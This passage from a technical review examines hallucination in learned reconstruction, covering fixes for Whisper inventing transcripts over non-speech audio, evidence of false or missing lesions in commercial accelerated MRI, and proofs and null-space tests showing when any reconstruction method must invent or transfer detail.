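| Model | Steering | Non-speech files passed | English errors | Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 72.63% | 10.3% | 22.0% |
| Small | Last encoder layer | 14.11% | 11.3% | 79.0% |
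| Large-v3 | None | 86.88% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Large-v3 | Last encoder layer | 29.03% | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Large-v3 | Two encoder layers | 27.33% | 7.6% | 59.9% |

Steering two layers gave large-v3 its lowest rate of invented transcripts but nearly doubled its English errors. Steering only the last layer lowered the rate almost as much and added far fewer English errors. Neither setting is usable for Chinese. The group suggests this is because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. Even without steering, passing the signals through the autoencoder made Chinese transcripts worse.

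Stronger steering can also stop the model from transcribing speech. An earlier study of Whisper small, *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), used steering to reduce false detections of speech from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. With steering three times as strong, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate was 98.4%.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't arise only in the decoder, since the encoder's signals already reflect it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because pushing the encoder's signals towards those of recordings that Whisper rejects would reduce invented transcripts even if the fault lay entirely in how the decoder responds to the unaltered signals.

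### Projecting away the invention directions

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder's signals instead. They ran Whisper on 1,200 environmental sounds and separated those for which it invented text from those it correctly rejected. By subtracting the signals of the second group from those of the first, they found the few directions in which the two differ most. During transcription, the software removes the part of each signal h that lies along these directions:

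new h = h − α (hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. If a signal has two numbers, (3, 4), and the invention direction is the first axis, full removal leaves (0, 4). For large-v3, the pair used four directions in one late layer. Removing them raises the no-speech probability on non-speech sounds, so Whisper's own threshold rejects more of them.

Applying the projection to every recording lowered the average rate of invented text from 31.31% to 2.44% across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds, but it also made Whisper reject real speech. The pair therefore added a gate, which transcribes the recording normally and then transcribes it again with the projection only if the no-speech probability reaches a low threshold, 0.05 for large-v3. With the gate, the average rate was 3.74%. The table gives the results for large-v3 alone, including a test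 with WhisperX, which runs a voice detector before Whisper. The last two columns are for clear audiobook recordings.

| Method | Invented text on non-speech sounds | Word error rate | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| WhisperX | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Projection on every recording | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

WhisperX, which uses a separate voice detector, almost matched the gated projection at removing invented transcripts and did less harm to speech. In a recording of 1,000 segments, 900 of them with speech, these rates mean that WhisperX would leave about five invented transcripts and lose no speech, while the gated projection would leave about four and lose 26 segments of real speech. The extra inventions the projection prevented would outnumber the speech segments it lost only if over 70% of the segments had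 no speech.

However, clear audiobook readings are easy for a voice detector, and the comparison may be closer for mumbled or noisy speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also suggest that software could flag rejected segments for a person to check instead of discarding them. If someone does check them, wrongly rejecting a segment would do less harm.

### Testing silence and speech together

A recogniser that returns nothing has a perfect score on non-speech sounds, so a test of those sounds alone would rank the ruined decoder in the *Calm-Whisper* experiment first. Zolkepli's benchmark therefore scores both kinds of error in the same run. It has 11,852 clips in eight groups:

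- 42 clips of silence with faint background noise, 600 of music and 1,168 of other non-speech sounds, for which the correct output is nothing.
- 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase repeats a known number of times.
- 1,200 clips of speech in noise, 4,694 of real Malaysian speech, 88 of single phrases and 2,620 of English audiobooks.

Large-v3 wrote words for 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the other sounds. A separate test checks whether a model can still transcribe the phrases it tends to invent when somebody really says them. Zolkepli generated such phrases in 83 languages with text-to-speech software and kept 6,267 clips for testing. Large-v3 recovered 69.8% of them.

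Zolkepli also tested a version of Whisper that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had retrained for Malay on data that included non-speech sounds. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the spoken phrases and returned nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated words. Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. But retraining for Malay also made the model worse at other languages, and most of the phrases were in those languages, so this is another possible explanation.

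The better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Zolkepli retrained large-v3 with 33 settings, running each setting twice. Both runs used the same ordinary speech and the same non-speech sounds with empty transcripts, but only one included 22,845 spoken examples of commonly invented phrases. With those examples, the network has to use the sound rather than ban a phrase outright, because it must transcribe "thank you for watching" when someone says it and suppress it over music.

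With the spoken examples, the model wrote words less often when a real recording contained no voice in 31 of the 33 pairs, and it recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The median improvements were about 12 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

| Model | Words over silence | Words over real voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | 61.9% | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version | 16.7% | 8.5% | 41.1% |
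| Best retrained model | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% |
| Same settings, no spoken examples | – | 15.0% | 51.1% |

The best model's 2.4% on silence is a single clip out of 42. It still wrote words for almost half of the real recordings without a voice. These are unusually hard, because Zolkepli collected them from places where large-v3 wrote words but a voice detector found no speech. On English audiobooks, its word error rate rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, just above the 4.0% limit Zolkepli sets for a usable model. Its errors in other languages also rose, as they did in every retrained model.

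The experiment also doesn't show that the gain came from the invented phrases themselves. Adding the spoken examples cut the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so the prior odds that the correct transcript is empty fell from more than three to one to slightly below even. The same amount of ordinary speech would have changed the odds equally, but Zolkepli didn't test it. The spoken test phrases came from the same kind of software as the training ones, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with synthetic voices.

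A developer relying on the usual training error would have wrongly left out the spoken examples. The median error was 0.322 without them and 0.621 with them, because an empty transcript is easy to predict.

### Students trained on Whisper's transcripts

Many developers make a smaller or more specialised recogniser by distillation. They run a large model over unlabelled recordings and train a new one, the student, on the resulting transcripts. Developers made Distil-Whisper this way, as well as the training data for some of Nvidia's recognisers. They know that Whisper invents text, so they filter out transcripts that look wrong.

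Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the evidence of the fault without correcting it. Suppose Whisper transcribes a clip of music as "thank you for watching". The filter deletes the clip, so the student model is not trained on the false sentence, but it is also not trained to match the clip with an empty transcript. Its training data contain no examples of what to write when nobody speaks, so its output in those cases depends on what it has learned from speech.

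This gap is hard to notice when a student model is tested on speech collections, because their makers have usually cut out the parts without speech. Only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube recordings cut in this way, produced the loops or invented words that Zolkepli searched for, compared with 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube clips.

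The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test a distilled student, and there is some evidence against it. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Distil-Whisper's developers that Distil-Whisper invents less than Whisper on long recordings. Nvidia also trained its Canary-1B-v2 recogniser with added non-speech sounds. That should reduce inventions, but the Malay model's results suggest it could also make the recogniser miss real speech. Running the students on both halves of the benchmark would show which effect is larger.

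## Learned MRI reconstruction in hospitals, 2023–2026

Radiologists usually can't check an accelerated MRI scan against a slower one, because the fast scan has replaced it, whereas a doctor can check a transcript against the recording if the clinic has kept it. Haller et al. (2025) review the commercial products in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* and point out that radiologists may be legally responsible for judging the software without the scan that would reveal its errors.

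### What the products do

Siemens, Canon and Philips all have learned reconstruction for their scanners. The best documented product is Siemens' Deep Resolve Boost, which takes over parallel imaging, the step that combines data from the receiver coils. The picture gets noisier as the scanner skips more lines. In *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, Mario Zeller of Siemens gives the signal-to-noise ratio as at most 71% of the original at twofold acceleration, 58% at threefold and 50% at fourfold. Boost uses networks trained to remove this noise, along with constraints that keep the picture consistent with the raw data.

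A second network, Deep Resolve Sharp, can then double the acquired resolution in each direction, turning a scan of 256 by 256 pixels into one of 512 by 512, according to Siemens Healthineers' *Clinical Impact of Deep Resolve in MSK Imaging*. Siemens' training course, *MR Deep Resolve*, explains that Sharp checks its result against the acquired data. That check can't cover the finest detail, because the scanner recorded no data at that scale.

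Canon sells AiCE, which removes noise, and PIQE, which also enlarges the image and reduces the ripples that form beside sharp edges. Philips builds on compressed sensing with a network called Adaptive-CS-Network. Other companies sell software that works on finished images from any scanner, and Haller et al. used such software to clean up images from a 19-year-old scanner. Most products speed up scans two to four times, and their makers publish little about how they work.

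Scanner makers usually get such a tool cleared as a new "sequence", or type of scan, on their machines. Most of these products are in class II at the US Food and Drug Administration or class IIa in Europe, both intermediate risk classes. To sell a class II device in the US, the maker typically has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This standard doesn't in itself limit how many false lesions the software may add or how many real ones it may remove, and Haller et al. note that many countries have no standard for the acceptable number of artifacts in a scan.

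Learned reconstruction shortens MRI scans by varying amounts. In *Deep Resolve*, Siemens advertises brain scans that are 70% faster, and UCLA Radiology (2025) reports cutting one neck-spine scan from 25 minutes to about six. Haller et al. cite a study of 7,346 examinations on ten scanners, in which a tool built into the scanner shortened scans by up to 27% and an independent one by up to 53%. The built-in tool barely changed how long each patient spent in the room, because positioning and preparation take as long as before.

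### What reader studies can detect

The strongest evidence for benefit comes from studies in which the same patients have both a standard and an accelerated scan. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes one by Altmann and colleagues with 211 patients, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. The accelerated scan was four times faster, and readers rated its quality and their own confidence higher. The study also tested whether the scans were interchangeable, which broadly means that readers disagree no more often when one of them uses the accelerated scan than when all use the standard one. The scans met this standard on most measures, with a margin of 5%.

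This is good evidence for stroke, which was common in the group. But a 5% margin allows almost one extra disagreement in 20 patients, so the design can't rule out rarer errors. If the software added a false lesion to the images of one patient in 200, there would be about a 35% chance that none of 211 patients had one, and a single case would look like an ordinary disagreement between readers. A hospital that scans 20,000 patients a year would have about 100 such cases.

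Haller et al. asked manufacturers for their published studies and received 93, covering about 12,000 patients.

| What the studies assessed | Scanner makers' tools (82 studies) | Independent tools (11 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual image quality | 94% | 91% |
| Signal or contrast against noise in large areas | 94% | 64% |
| Small lesions, clearly | 22% | 82% |
| Small lesions, unclear whether assessed | 44% | 9% |

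The manufacturers chose what to send, so the collection probably leans towards favourable results. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the studies of scanner makers' tools clearly examined small lesions, the findings a prior is most likely to overwrite.

Scoring forms can also lack an item for false detail. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Siemens, had three blinded readers score 75 knee examinations with standard reconstruction and 75 with learned reconstruction. The readers rated overall quality, anatomical clarity, fat suppression, and artifacts from motion or foreign bodies, so a convincing false tear would not lower any of the scores.

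In *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), one of them from Philips, used full nine-minute scans of ten healthy volunteers as a reference. The 22 patients, who might have had lesions, had no full scan, so the study compared their learned fourfold acceleration with a weaker reference, a conventional twofold acceleration.

### A cartilage injury that the standard scan did not show

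Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, describe a 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip. The radiologists injected contrast fluid into the joint, pulled on the leg to open the joint, and scanned the hip twice. The conventional scan took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed a healthy joint. The accelerated scan, with Deep Resolve Boost, took 2 minutes 3 seconds and showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse defect on the head of the femur.

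Haller et al. suggest that radiologists can recognise a hallucination because it tends to appear in only one slice. This hallucination appeared in at least eleven consecutive slices. A surgeon with only the fast scan would have had a plausible but false explanation for the patient's pain.

The case has two weaknesses. First, Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional scan as the truth, but it had lower resolution, and nobody looked inside the joint to check. The sharper scan may have shown something real, though this is less likely. Second, the settings were more demanding than the threefold acceleration suggests. Each image element covered about a quarter of the area it had in the conventional scan, and the measurement took two thirds of the time. Signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the size of the element and to the square root of the measurement time, so the raw data had roughly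 a fifth of the conventional scan's ratio.

Haller et al. claim that hallucinations "have not been reported with commercial tools using recommended protocols". The hip scan seems to contradict them, since its acceleration was within the usual two to four times. A manufacturer could answer that the resolution was too ambitious. But then hospitals can't use the acceleration factor, the number they usually discuss, to tell how much the picture depends on the prior.

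### New artifacts in brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues cite a larger clinical study to argue that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for neuroradiology*, by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues in the American Journal of Neuroradiology, compared accelerated scans using Boost with standard ones. Quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases and unchanged or better in 95.7% of sequences. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly outlined.

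If the figures for quality and new artifacts refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% of those sequences had both a new artifact and a quality rating no worse than the standard scan's. In two patients, the accelerated images looked slightly better overall but had false signals in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other sequences, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

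The 84.8% counts new artifacts of every kind, many of which could be ordinary, so it is not a hallucination rate. Zeller warns that removing noise can make known artifacts stand out, and that changing the acceleration moves them. Tissue outside the field of view can fold into the picture in a new place, and traces of pulsing blood or fluid can also shift. The new artifacts were most common in the brainstem and deep grey matter, which lie far from the coils, where parallel imaging tends to amplify noise most.

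The two temporal-lobe signals are hallucinations under the definition based on plausibility, because a reader could mistake them for disease. They would meet that definition even if the network did not invent them. Reconstructing the same accelerated data without the network would help show whether it did, because a false signal that appeared in both images would have come from the faster scan.

### Why quality scores rise

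A common measure of image quality is the signal-to-noise ratio, the average brightness of a uniform area divided by its random variation. If the average is 100 and the variation is 10, the ratio is 10. If software then moves every pixel 80% of the way to the average, the variation drops to 2 and the ratio rises to 50. But a one-pixel lesion that was 30 brighter than its surroundings is now only 6 brighter, so its contrast relative to the noise is still 3 and it is no easier to distinguish from noise.

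Real networks are more selective than this, but experiments show a similar effect. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* compared conventional and Deep Resolve breast images reconstructed from the same raw data. Deep Resolve significantly improved the signal-to-noise ratio and how well structures stood out to readers, but the measured contrast hardly changed. In *Accelerating brain T2-weighted imaging using artificial intelligence–assisted compressed sensing*, a study of 98 patients, images from a 35-second scan had a median quality score of 4 out of 5. A further learned reconstruction step raised the score to 5, the same as for the standard 159-second scan.

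Granstedt and colleagues accept that methods of this kind can help people read an image, even though the methods can't add information to it. Noise distracts readers, and a faint lesion may be easier to find without it. But readers also use noise to judge how much to trust an image, and Zeller concedes that the smoothness of Boost's images can mislead radiologists trained on conventional ones. In Zeller's example with a quarter of the original signal-to-noise ratio, the conventional image is mostly noise, while Boost's keeps the coarse structures and smooths away the fine ones. This is hard to reconcile with Canon's statement that AiCE removes noise "without affecting the signal coming from tissues", at least when the signal is weak.

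### Lesions that fade and volumes that shift

Haller et al. show a commercial brain scan, shortened from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, in which several small white-matter lesions became harder to see. In another patient, probable tiny metastases disappeared on an accelerated commercial follow-up scan and were visible again on the next standard one. In a third case, an accelerated scan of the lower spine suggested a tumour that a standard scan days later didn't show. This may not have been a reconstruction error, as Haller et al. suspect the altered scan timing.

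The review also cites a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, in which readers missed five on the accelerated images. They were most likely to miss lesions under 4 millimetres that took up little contrast agent. Haller et al. partly blame an unusual protocol, and add that missing one more small metastasis may matter little to a patient with several. It could matter a great deal to a patient with no others. Haller et al. still conclude that hallucinations are probably rare at recommended settings. One of the seven authors holds stock in Subtle Medical, which sells such software, and another runs a company called AI Medical.

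Software that measures the brain can also give different results on accelerated scans. In a study of multiple sclerosis cited by Haller et al., they made the brain appear 0.9% smaller and the thalamus, a structure deep inside it, 4% larger. A healthy brain shrinks by about 1% a year, so a clinic that switched to accelerated scans between two visits could record nearly a year's shrinkage that had not happened.

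### Checking against a second sequence

Each MRI sequence measures the tissue differently and has its own noise, so a false signal in one is unlikely to appear at the same spot in another. Hakim and colleagues excluded lesions in the temporal lobes by comparing sequences in this way. The check is weaker if every sequence uses the same fast reconstruction, since the network could make the same error in all of them. Some real lesions also appear in only one sequence, so a radiologist who dismisses every such finding will miss a few of them. If the reconstruction removes a real lesion, the radiologist has no reason to look at a second sequence.

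In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (2025), Asari, Yasaka and colleagues looked for microbleeds, tiny traces of old bleeding, in 69 patients. They used a separate 3D sequence as the reference, which lets a study count both missed and invented bleeds. Super-resolution reconstruction, which sharpens the image, detected microbleeds better than ordinary learned reconstruction, but the study didn't compare either with a conventional method.

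Sometimes there is no time for a second sequence. *Ultra-Fast Sub-Minute Brain MRI with Deep-Learning-reconstruction for Anesthesia-Free Emergency Imaging in Children* describes a Deep Resolve Boost scan that images a child's brain from three directions in 47 seconds instead of 202. The readers saw only this one type of image, though the three directions are separate measurements and so offer a partial check. Avoiding an anaesthetic is a large benefit. However, Bosbach and colleagues ask whether a tool trained on adult scans works equally well for children, and say researchers would need Siemens' training data to assess such questions. The U-Net that Bhadra and colleagues trained on adult brains lost its advantage on children's scans.

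Siemens offers a check that needs no extra scan time. Since software version XB10A, Boost can first produce a conventional "preview" from the same accelerated data. Zeller advises users to treat the settings as too ambitious if they wouldn't make a clinical decision from the preview. In effect, this tests whether the measurement could support the diagnosis without the learned prior. Zeller recommends the check for setting up new protocols, so a radiologist reading an individual patient's scan may never see the preview.

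## Proofs that some invention is unavoidable, and tests built on them, 2025–2026

Siemens' preview shows a radiologist what one set of accelerated data can support without the learned prior. Mathematicians have studied the more general question of how well any method, learned or classical, could do with a given kind of data. The answer depends on whether several realistic images fit the same data and how much those images differ.

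### Two images with nearly the same data

*The troublesome kernel*, the paper with the tests of the bird and the SIAM logo, appeared in its final form in the journal SIAM Review in 2025. "Kernel" is another name for the null space. Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method cannot accurately recover two different images from nearly identical data without becoming unstable:

1. Take two images, x and x′, that look different but produce nearly the same data, so that ‖Ax − Ax′‖ is at most a small number η.
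2. Suppose a method recovers both images to within η.
3. Its two outputs are then more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, because each is within η of its own image.
4. The two sets of data are at most η apart, so between them the output changes at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η times as much as the data.
5. If the noise happens to equal the difference between the two sets of data, the method returns x′ when the true image was x, including any detail that only x′ contains.

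If the left pixel of the two-pixel camera is a thousandth more sensitive than the right one, the image (9, 1) gives a reading of 10.009 and (5, 5) gives 10.005. The images are 5.66 apart (the square root of 4² + 4²), but their readings differ by only 0.004. A method that recovers both images to within 0.004 must therefore amplify the change in the reading at least 1,412 times, so noise of 0.004 is enough to turn an even patch into a bright spot.

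A stable method can instead copy detail from one image into another, which Gottschling and colleagues call detail transfer. Suppose its output never changes by more than the reading does. If it recovers (9, 1) to within 0.004, its output for (5, 5) must be within 0.008 of (9, 1), so it draws a bright spot where there is none. A network can therefore pass every stability test and still hallucinate. A method can avoid both instability and detail transfer only by recovering neither image well, for example by returning (7, 3) for both.

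To demonstrate detail transfer, the group trained a network to recover a brain image from simulated MRI data at 5x acceleration. They had drawn two details into the image, a Mickey Mouse figure that was invisible to the scanner and a thumb that was clearly visible. When the network received data from the same brain without the drawings, it added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The group got a similar result in CT with 50 views, where the network added the word "SIAM" to a clean image. They had deliberately trained the networks on these details, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

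An MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that collects a quarter of the data with one coil leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing the data. Invented details can also arise without a null space if some features barely affect the data. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, by Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, analyses the trade-off between stability and accuracy for networks on problems where no data are missing.

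The proof covers every reconstruction method, but classical methods based on sparsity can avoid its conclusion if any two different sparse images give clearly different data. In that case, no pair of sparse images satisfies step 1. FIRENET's guarantee depends on a condition of this kind.

### Why a good test score is not enough

A network that overfits learns its training examples too closely and fails on new images. Developers detect this by testing the network on images they kept out of training, but such a test can miss detail transfer. Gottschling and colleagues prove that any method that does well on a finite set of images will hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many larger collections that contain that set. The finite set can include both the training and the test images.

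However, this theorem is weaker than it may seem. The proof builds each larger collection by taking an image the method recovers well and adding many versions of it with a nearly invisible detail. The method returns something close to the original image for all of them and so misses the detail. The proof doesn't show whether the brains of a hospital's patients form such a collection, which depends on anatomy. The group also shows that an algorithm given the larger collection can produce networks that don't hallucinate on it, so avoiding hallucinations depends on knowing which images can occur.

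Training also doesn't directly guide a network towards the best answer when several images fit the data. Suppose (9, 1) and (5, 5) both occur, but only (9, 1) is in the training set. A network can learn to return (9, 1) with no training error, but it will be wrong by 5.66 whenever the true image is (5, 5). Returning (7, 3) would halve the largest error, but no training example has (7, 3) as its correct answer.

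The group's theorem on how often noise triggers these faults is also limited. Under the conditions above, random noise has some chance of causing a false detail, but the chance may be tiny. The theorem gives a high probability only for noise with a small systematic offset in a harmful direction. To show that such an offset need not be tailored to the patient, the group took harmful disturbances calculated for one image and used them as offsets in noise added to another, which badly damaged AUTOMAP's pictures. This answers part of the objection to deliberate disturbances, but a scanner's noise would still have to be offset in a harmful direction by chance.

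### Half the distance between the farthest images

Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds*, calculate how small the largest error can be. They start from the feasible set, the realistic images that fit a given measurement. Its diameter is the distance between its two farthest-apart images. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter across all measurements.

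Suppose the two-pixel camera, again with equally sensitive pixels, reads 10, and the only realistic images with this sum are (9, 1) and (5, 5), which are 5.66 apart. The distances from any method's output to the two images add up to at least 5.66, so the method errs by at least 2.83 on one of them. The output (7, 3) achieves this minimum because it is 2.83 from both.

In general, the largest error of the best possible method is between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. Half isn't always achievable. For example, if three images are all the same distance apart, the best output is at their centre, 58% of that distance from each.

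The best output in this sense is usually a compromise that looks like none of the candidates, much as the posterior mean is blurry. A method that always returns a realistic image fitting the data can be wrong by the full diameter of the candidate set. For example, it might return (9, 1) when the true image is (5, 5), an error of 5.66, which is twice the smallest achievable worst-case error.

Noise enlarges the feasible set. If a camera measures one pixel directly with an error of up to 3, a reading of 10 fits any value from 7 to 13, and every method can be wrong by at least 3. The calculation requires a limit on the noise, but most real noise has no strict limit and only becomes less likely as it gets larger, so the user has to choose one. A higher limit gives a larger unavoidable error.

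### When a method transfers a detail

Iagaru and colleagues build on both papers to define exactly when a method hallucinates. Let f be the forward model without noise, φ the reconstruction method, x the true image and d a false detail. For a chosen set of possible noises e, the method hallucinates d on x with size η if:

- x + d is a realistic image;
- every output φ(f(x) + e) is within η of x + d, and at least η away from x;
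- for at least one of the noises, the output is exactly x + d.

If a method always returns (9, 1) for a reading of 10, and the true image is (5, 5), then d is (4, −4). Its output is at distance 0 from the false image and 5.66 from the true one, so η can be anything from 0 to 5.66. The group calls such a range the hallucination size interval.

This definition requires knowing the true image, so the group looked for a condition that doesn't. They assume that the method's outputs are realistic and consistent with the data, and that η is at most half the size of d. The method then hallucinates d on x if and only if it is accurate on x + d, in the following sense:

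- for at least one of the readings, it returns x + d exactly;
- for all of them, ‖φ(f(x + d) + e′) − (x + d)‖ ≤ η.

Here e′ is the noise that would have to be added to the data of x + d to give the same reading. The condition works because a reading of 10 can come from either (9, 1) or (5, 5), so a method that returns (9, 1) for that reading is accurate when the truth is (9, 1) and wrong when it is (5, 5). A tester can therefore check the method's accuracy on an image with a detail and ask whether the same image without the detail would also be realistic. If it would, and the data can't distinguish the two, accuracy on the first image is a warning that the method would add the detail to the second.

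The true image and the false one both fit the measured data to within the noise limit ε, so a transferred detail can change the noise-free data by at most 2ε. Checking an output for data consistency therefore rules out any hallucination that would change the data by more than that. The detail also can't be larger than the diameter of the feasible set.

Hallucinating smaller details is harder to avoid. Iagaru and colleagues prove that, for any η below half the diameter of the feasible set, a method with realistic outputs hallucinates some detail on some image that fits the data if it is too stable, meaning its outputs stay within η of a single image when the noise changes. The same holds if its outputs are consistent with the data and concentrated, meaning no more than η apart. As in the two-pixel example, if the outputs cluster around one image and the feasible set contains two images more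 than 2η apart, at least one of the two is far from the cluster and could be the truth.

A method that returns a single realistic image consistent with the data is always concentrated, so the theorem applies to it. Training with noise doesn't protect a network either, because it tends to make the network more stable, which is one of the two cases. Such training may still help indirectly by lowering the network's accuracy on particular images, since detail transfer requires that accuracy.

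The theorem also applies to a diffusion model whose samples are all alike. It does not apply if half the samples are (9, 1) and the other half are (5, 5), because they are too far apart. Together, those samples fairly represent the answers the data allow. But a doctor who receives only one of them is in the same position as a doctor using a method that gives a single answer.

Returning (7, 3) also avoids hallucination in this sense, provided (7, 3) is not a realistic image. The error is still 2.83, but anyone can see that something is wrong. The definition therefore doesn't count this kind of blur as hallucination, even if it hides a lesion.

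### Two tests that need no true image

Iagaru and colleagues turned the theory into two tests. One doesn't involve any particular reconstruction method and searches a collection of real images for two that fit the same measurement:

1. Pass every image in the collection through the forward model.
2. Keep the images whose data match the measurement to within the noise.
3. Find the two kept images that are farthest apart, and show them to a person.

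No method can be sure of an error smaller than half the distance between the two farthest images that fit the measurement. Suppose the collection is (9, 1), (5, 5), (2, 8) and (6, 1), the reading is the sum of the two values and equals 10, and the noise is below 0.5. The first three images fit, and the farthest two, (9, 1) and (2, 8), are 9.9 apart, so the unavoidable error is at least 4.95. Without (2, 8), the test would have given 2.83. Adding images can raise this number but never lower it, so a small collection can make a measurement look more informative than it is. The group proves that, as the collection grows, the distance approaches the true diameter, which is the largest distance between realistic images that fit, provided that the sampling leaves out no type of realistic image. If no image in the collection fits, the test gives no result.

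The other test examines a particular reconstruction. A radiologist might want to know whether a cyst in the image could be false, or whether the method could have missed a tumour in a region that looks healthy. The steps are:

1. Check that the reconstruction is realistic and fits the data.
2. Take the detail in question from another image and place it in the region of interest. To test whether a visible detail could be false, use a patch without it instead.
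3. Calculate the change this makes, and keep only its null part, the part that the data can't show.
4. Add the null part to the reconstruction, smooth the edges, and look at the result.

If the new image is realistic and shows something different, it fits the data about as well as the original, so the user can't tell from the data which is right. If the detail has become unrecognisable or the image looks wrong, the data contain information about that detail, and the user has more reason to trust the reconstruction.

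For example, suppose the reconstruction is (5, 5) and a user asks whether the left pixel could be 4 brighter. The change is (4, 0), its null part is (2, −2), and the new image is (7, 3). If this image looks realistic, the method may have missed a bright spot, though a weaker one than the user asked about. If the user instead asks whether both pixels could be 3 brighter, the change is (3, 3), its null part is (0, 0), and the answer is no.

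The test examines only the details that the user pastes in, so the user has to think of the right ones to check. Smoothing the edges also makes the new image fit the data slightly less well, although the group found the difference generally comparable to noise.

### Blurred digits

The group first tried the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, which they blurred and shrank from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They trained the same network three times, once without noise and once each with noise of strength 0.3 and 0.6. For comparison, the data of the most similar digits in the collection differed by only 0.2 to 0.4. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of training but counted them as realistic, because in practice a method will also be used on images missing from its training set.

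The network trained without noise recovered the first 100 test pictures almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. No two pictures in the collection give exactly the same small picture, so without noise the kernel size is zero and the theory allows perfect recovery. But by the argument in *The troublesome kernel*, a network that relies on tiny differences between the small pictures should be unstable, and it would probably do badly with a real camera.

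Judging by eye, the group found that the network hallucinated some digits with noise of 0.3, and did so more often and more severely with 0.6. In one case the network trained with the strongest noise turned a 4 into a 9, although the small image it received had no added noise. It had learned to treat differences of that size as noise, and its training set contained no 4s to correct this.

The upper end of the size interval, measured per pixel in the region that changed, was 0.85 and 0.90 for two hallucinated digits and 0.37 for a correctly recovered 7. Even a correct output can therefore have a size interval, so the definition needs a threshold to separate false digits from small inaccuracies. Iagaru and colleagues leave that threshold to experts in each field.

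### A cyst that leaves no trace

For MRI, the group used a standard U-Net and more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices at 8x acceleration, but found no two images with the same data. The right noise limit was unknown, so the group looked at the pairs of slices whose data were most alike. Even for these, the U-Net's reconstructions showed details that belonged to only one of the two brains, so the data differed by more than noise. Brains vary so much in detail that a collection of this size is unlikely to contain two whose accelerated scans would be indistinguishable.

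Pasting details into scans worked better. The group added blood vessels to one scan, removed some from another, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) in a third, and added a cyst of the pineal gland to a fourth. All four altered scans looked realistic and fitted the original data closely, but the U-Net's output showed no trace of the changes. If a patient really had that cyst, the U-Net would produce an image without it.

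The result was different for a larger abnormality, which the fastMRI annotations label as a mass. Much of it would have been visible in the data, so the U-Net could not have invented it while still fitting the data. Keeping only its null part changed its appearance considerably, and the group wasn't sure whether the altered version was realistic enough to count as something the U-Net might miss.

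Repeating the scan would not have exposed the missing detail. In a test with one of the altered scans as the truth, the U-Net made nearly the same error for ten different samples of noise, with outputs that varied by only about a hundredth of their distance from the truth.

To compare the errors with the theory, the group swapped the central ventricle in 2,000 slices, which gave 2,000 pairs of images with similar data. They dropped pairs whose data differed too much, pairs where the U-Net's output did not fit the data, and pairs where its two outputs differed too much relative to the change. This left 1,686 pairs. On each one, the larger of the U-Net's two errors was at least half the distance between the two images, as the proof requires, and usually well above that. Its output typically matched neither ventricle.

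The group had removed cases in which the network responded strongly to the change, so these 1,686 pairs don't show how often a U-Net misses a changed ventricle. They also simulated a single-coil scanner, and a cyst invisible to one coil at 8x may be partly visible to sixteen. The pasting test could in principle include the other coils, since the forward model would still be linear, and that version would be more useful to hospitals.

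### Satellite images

The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the ground in 13 colour bands, the sharpest of which have pixels 10 metres wide. Commercial satellites record finer detail, so many researchers try to sharpen Sentinel-2 images with neural networks. Iagaru and colleagues tested a diffusion model that splits each 10-metre pixel into 16 pixels 2.5 metres wide.

In one pasting test, researchers replaced buildings in good condition with buildings in bad condition. The change was almost entirely in the null space, so no method could tell the buildings' condition from the 10-metre image. In another test, they tried to remove a group of houses, but the null-space part of that change only blurred them. An analyst can therefore trust that something like houses is there, because any method that fits the data will show it.

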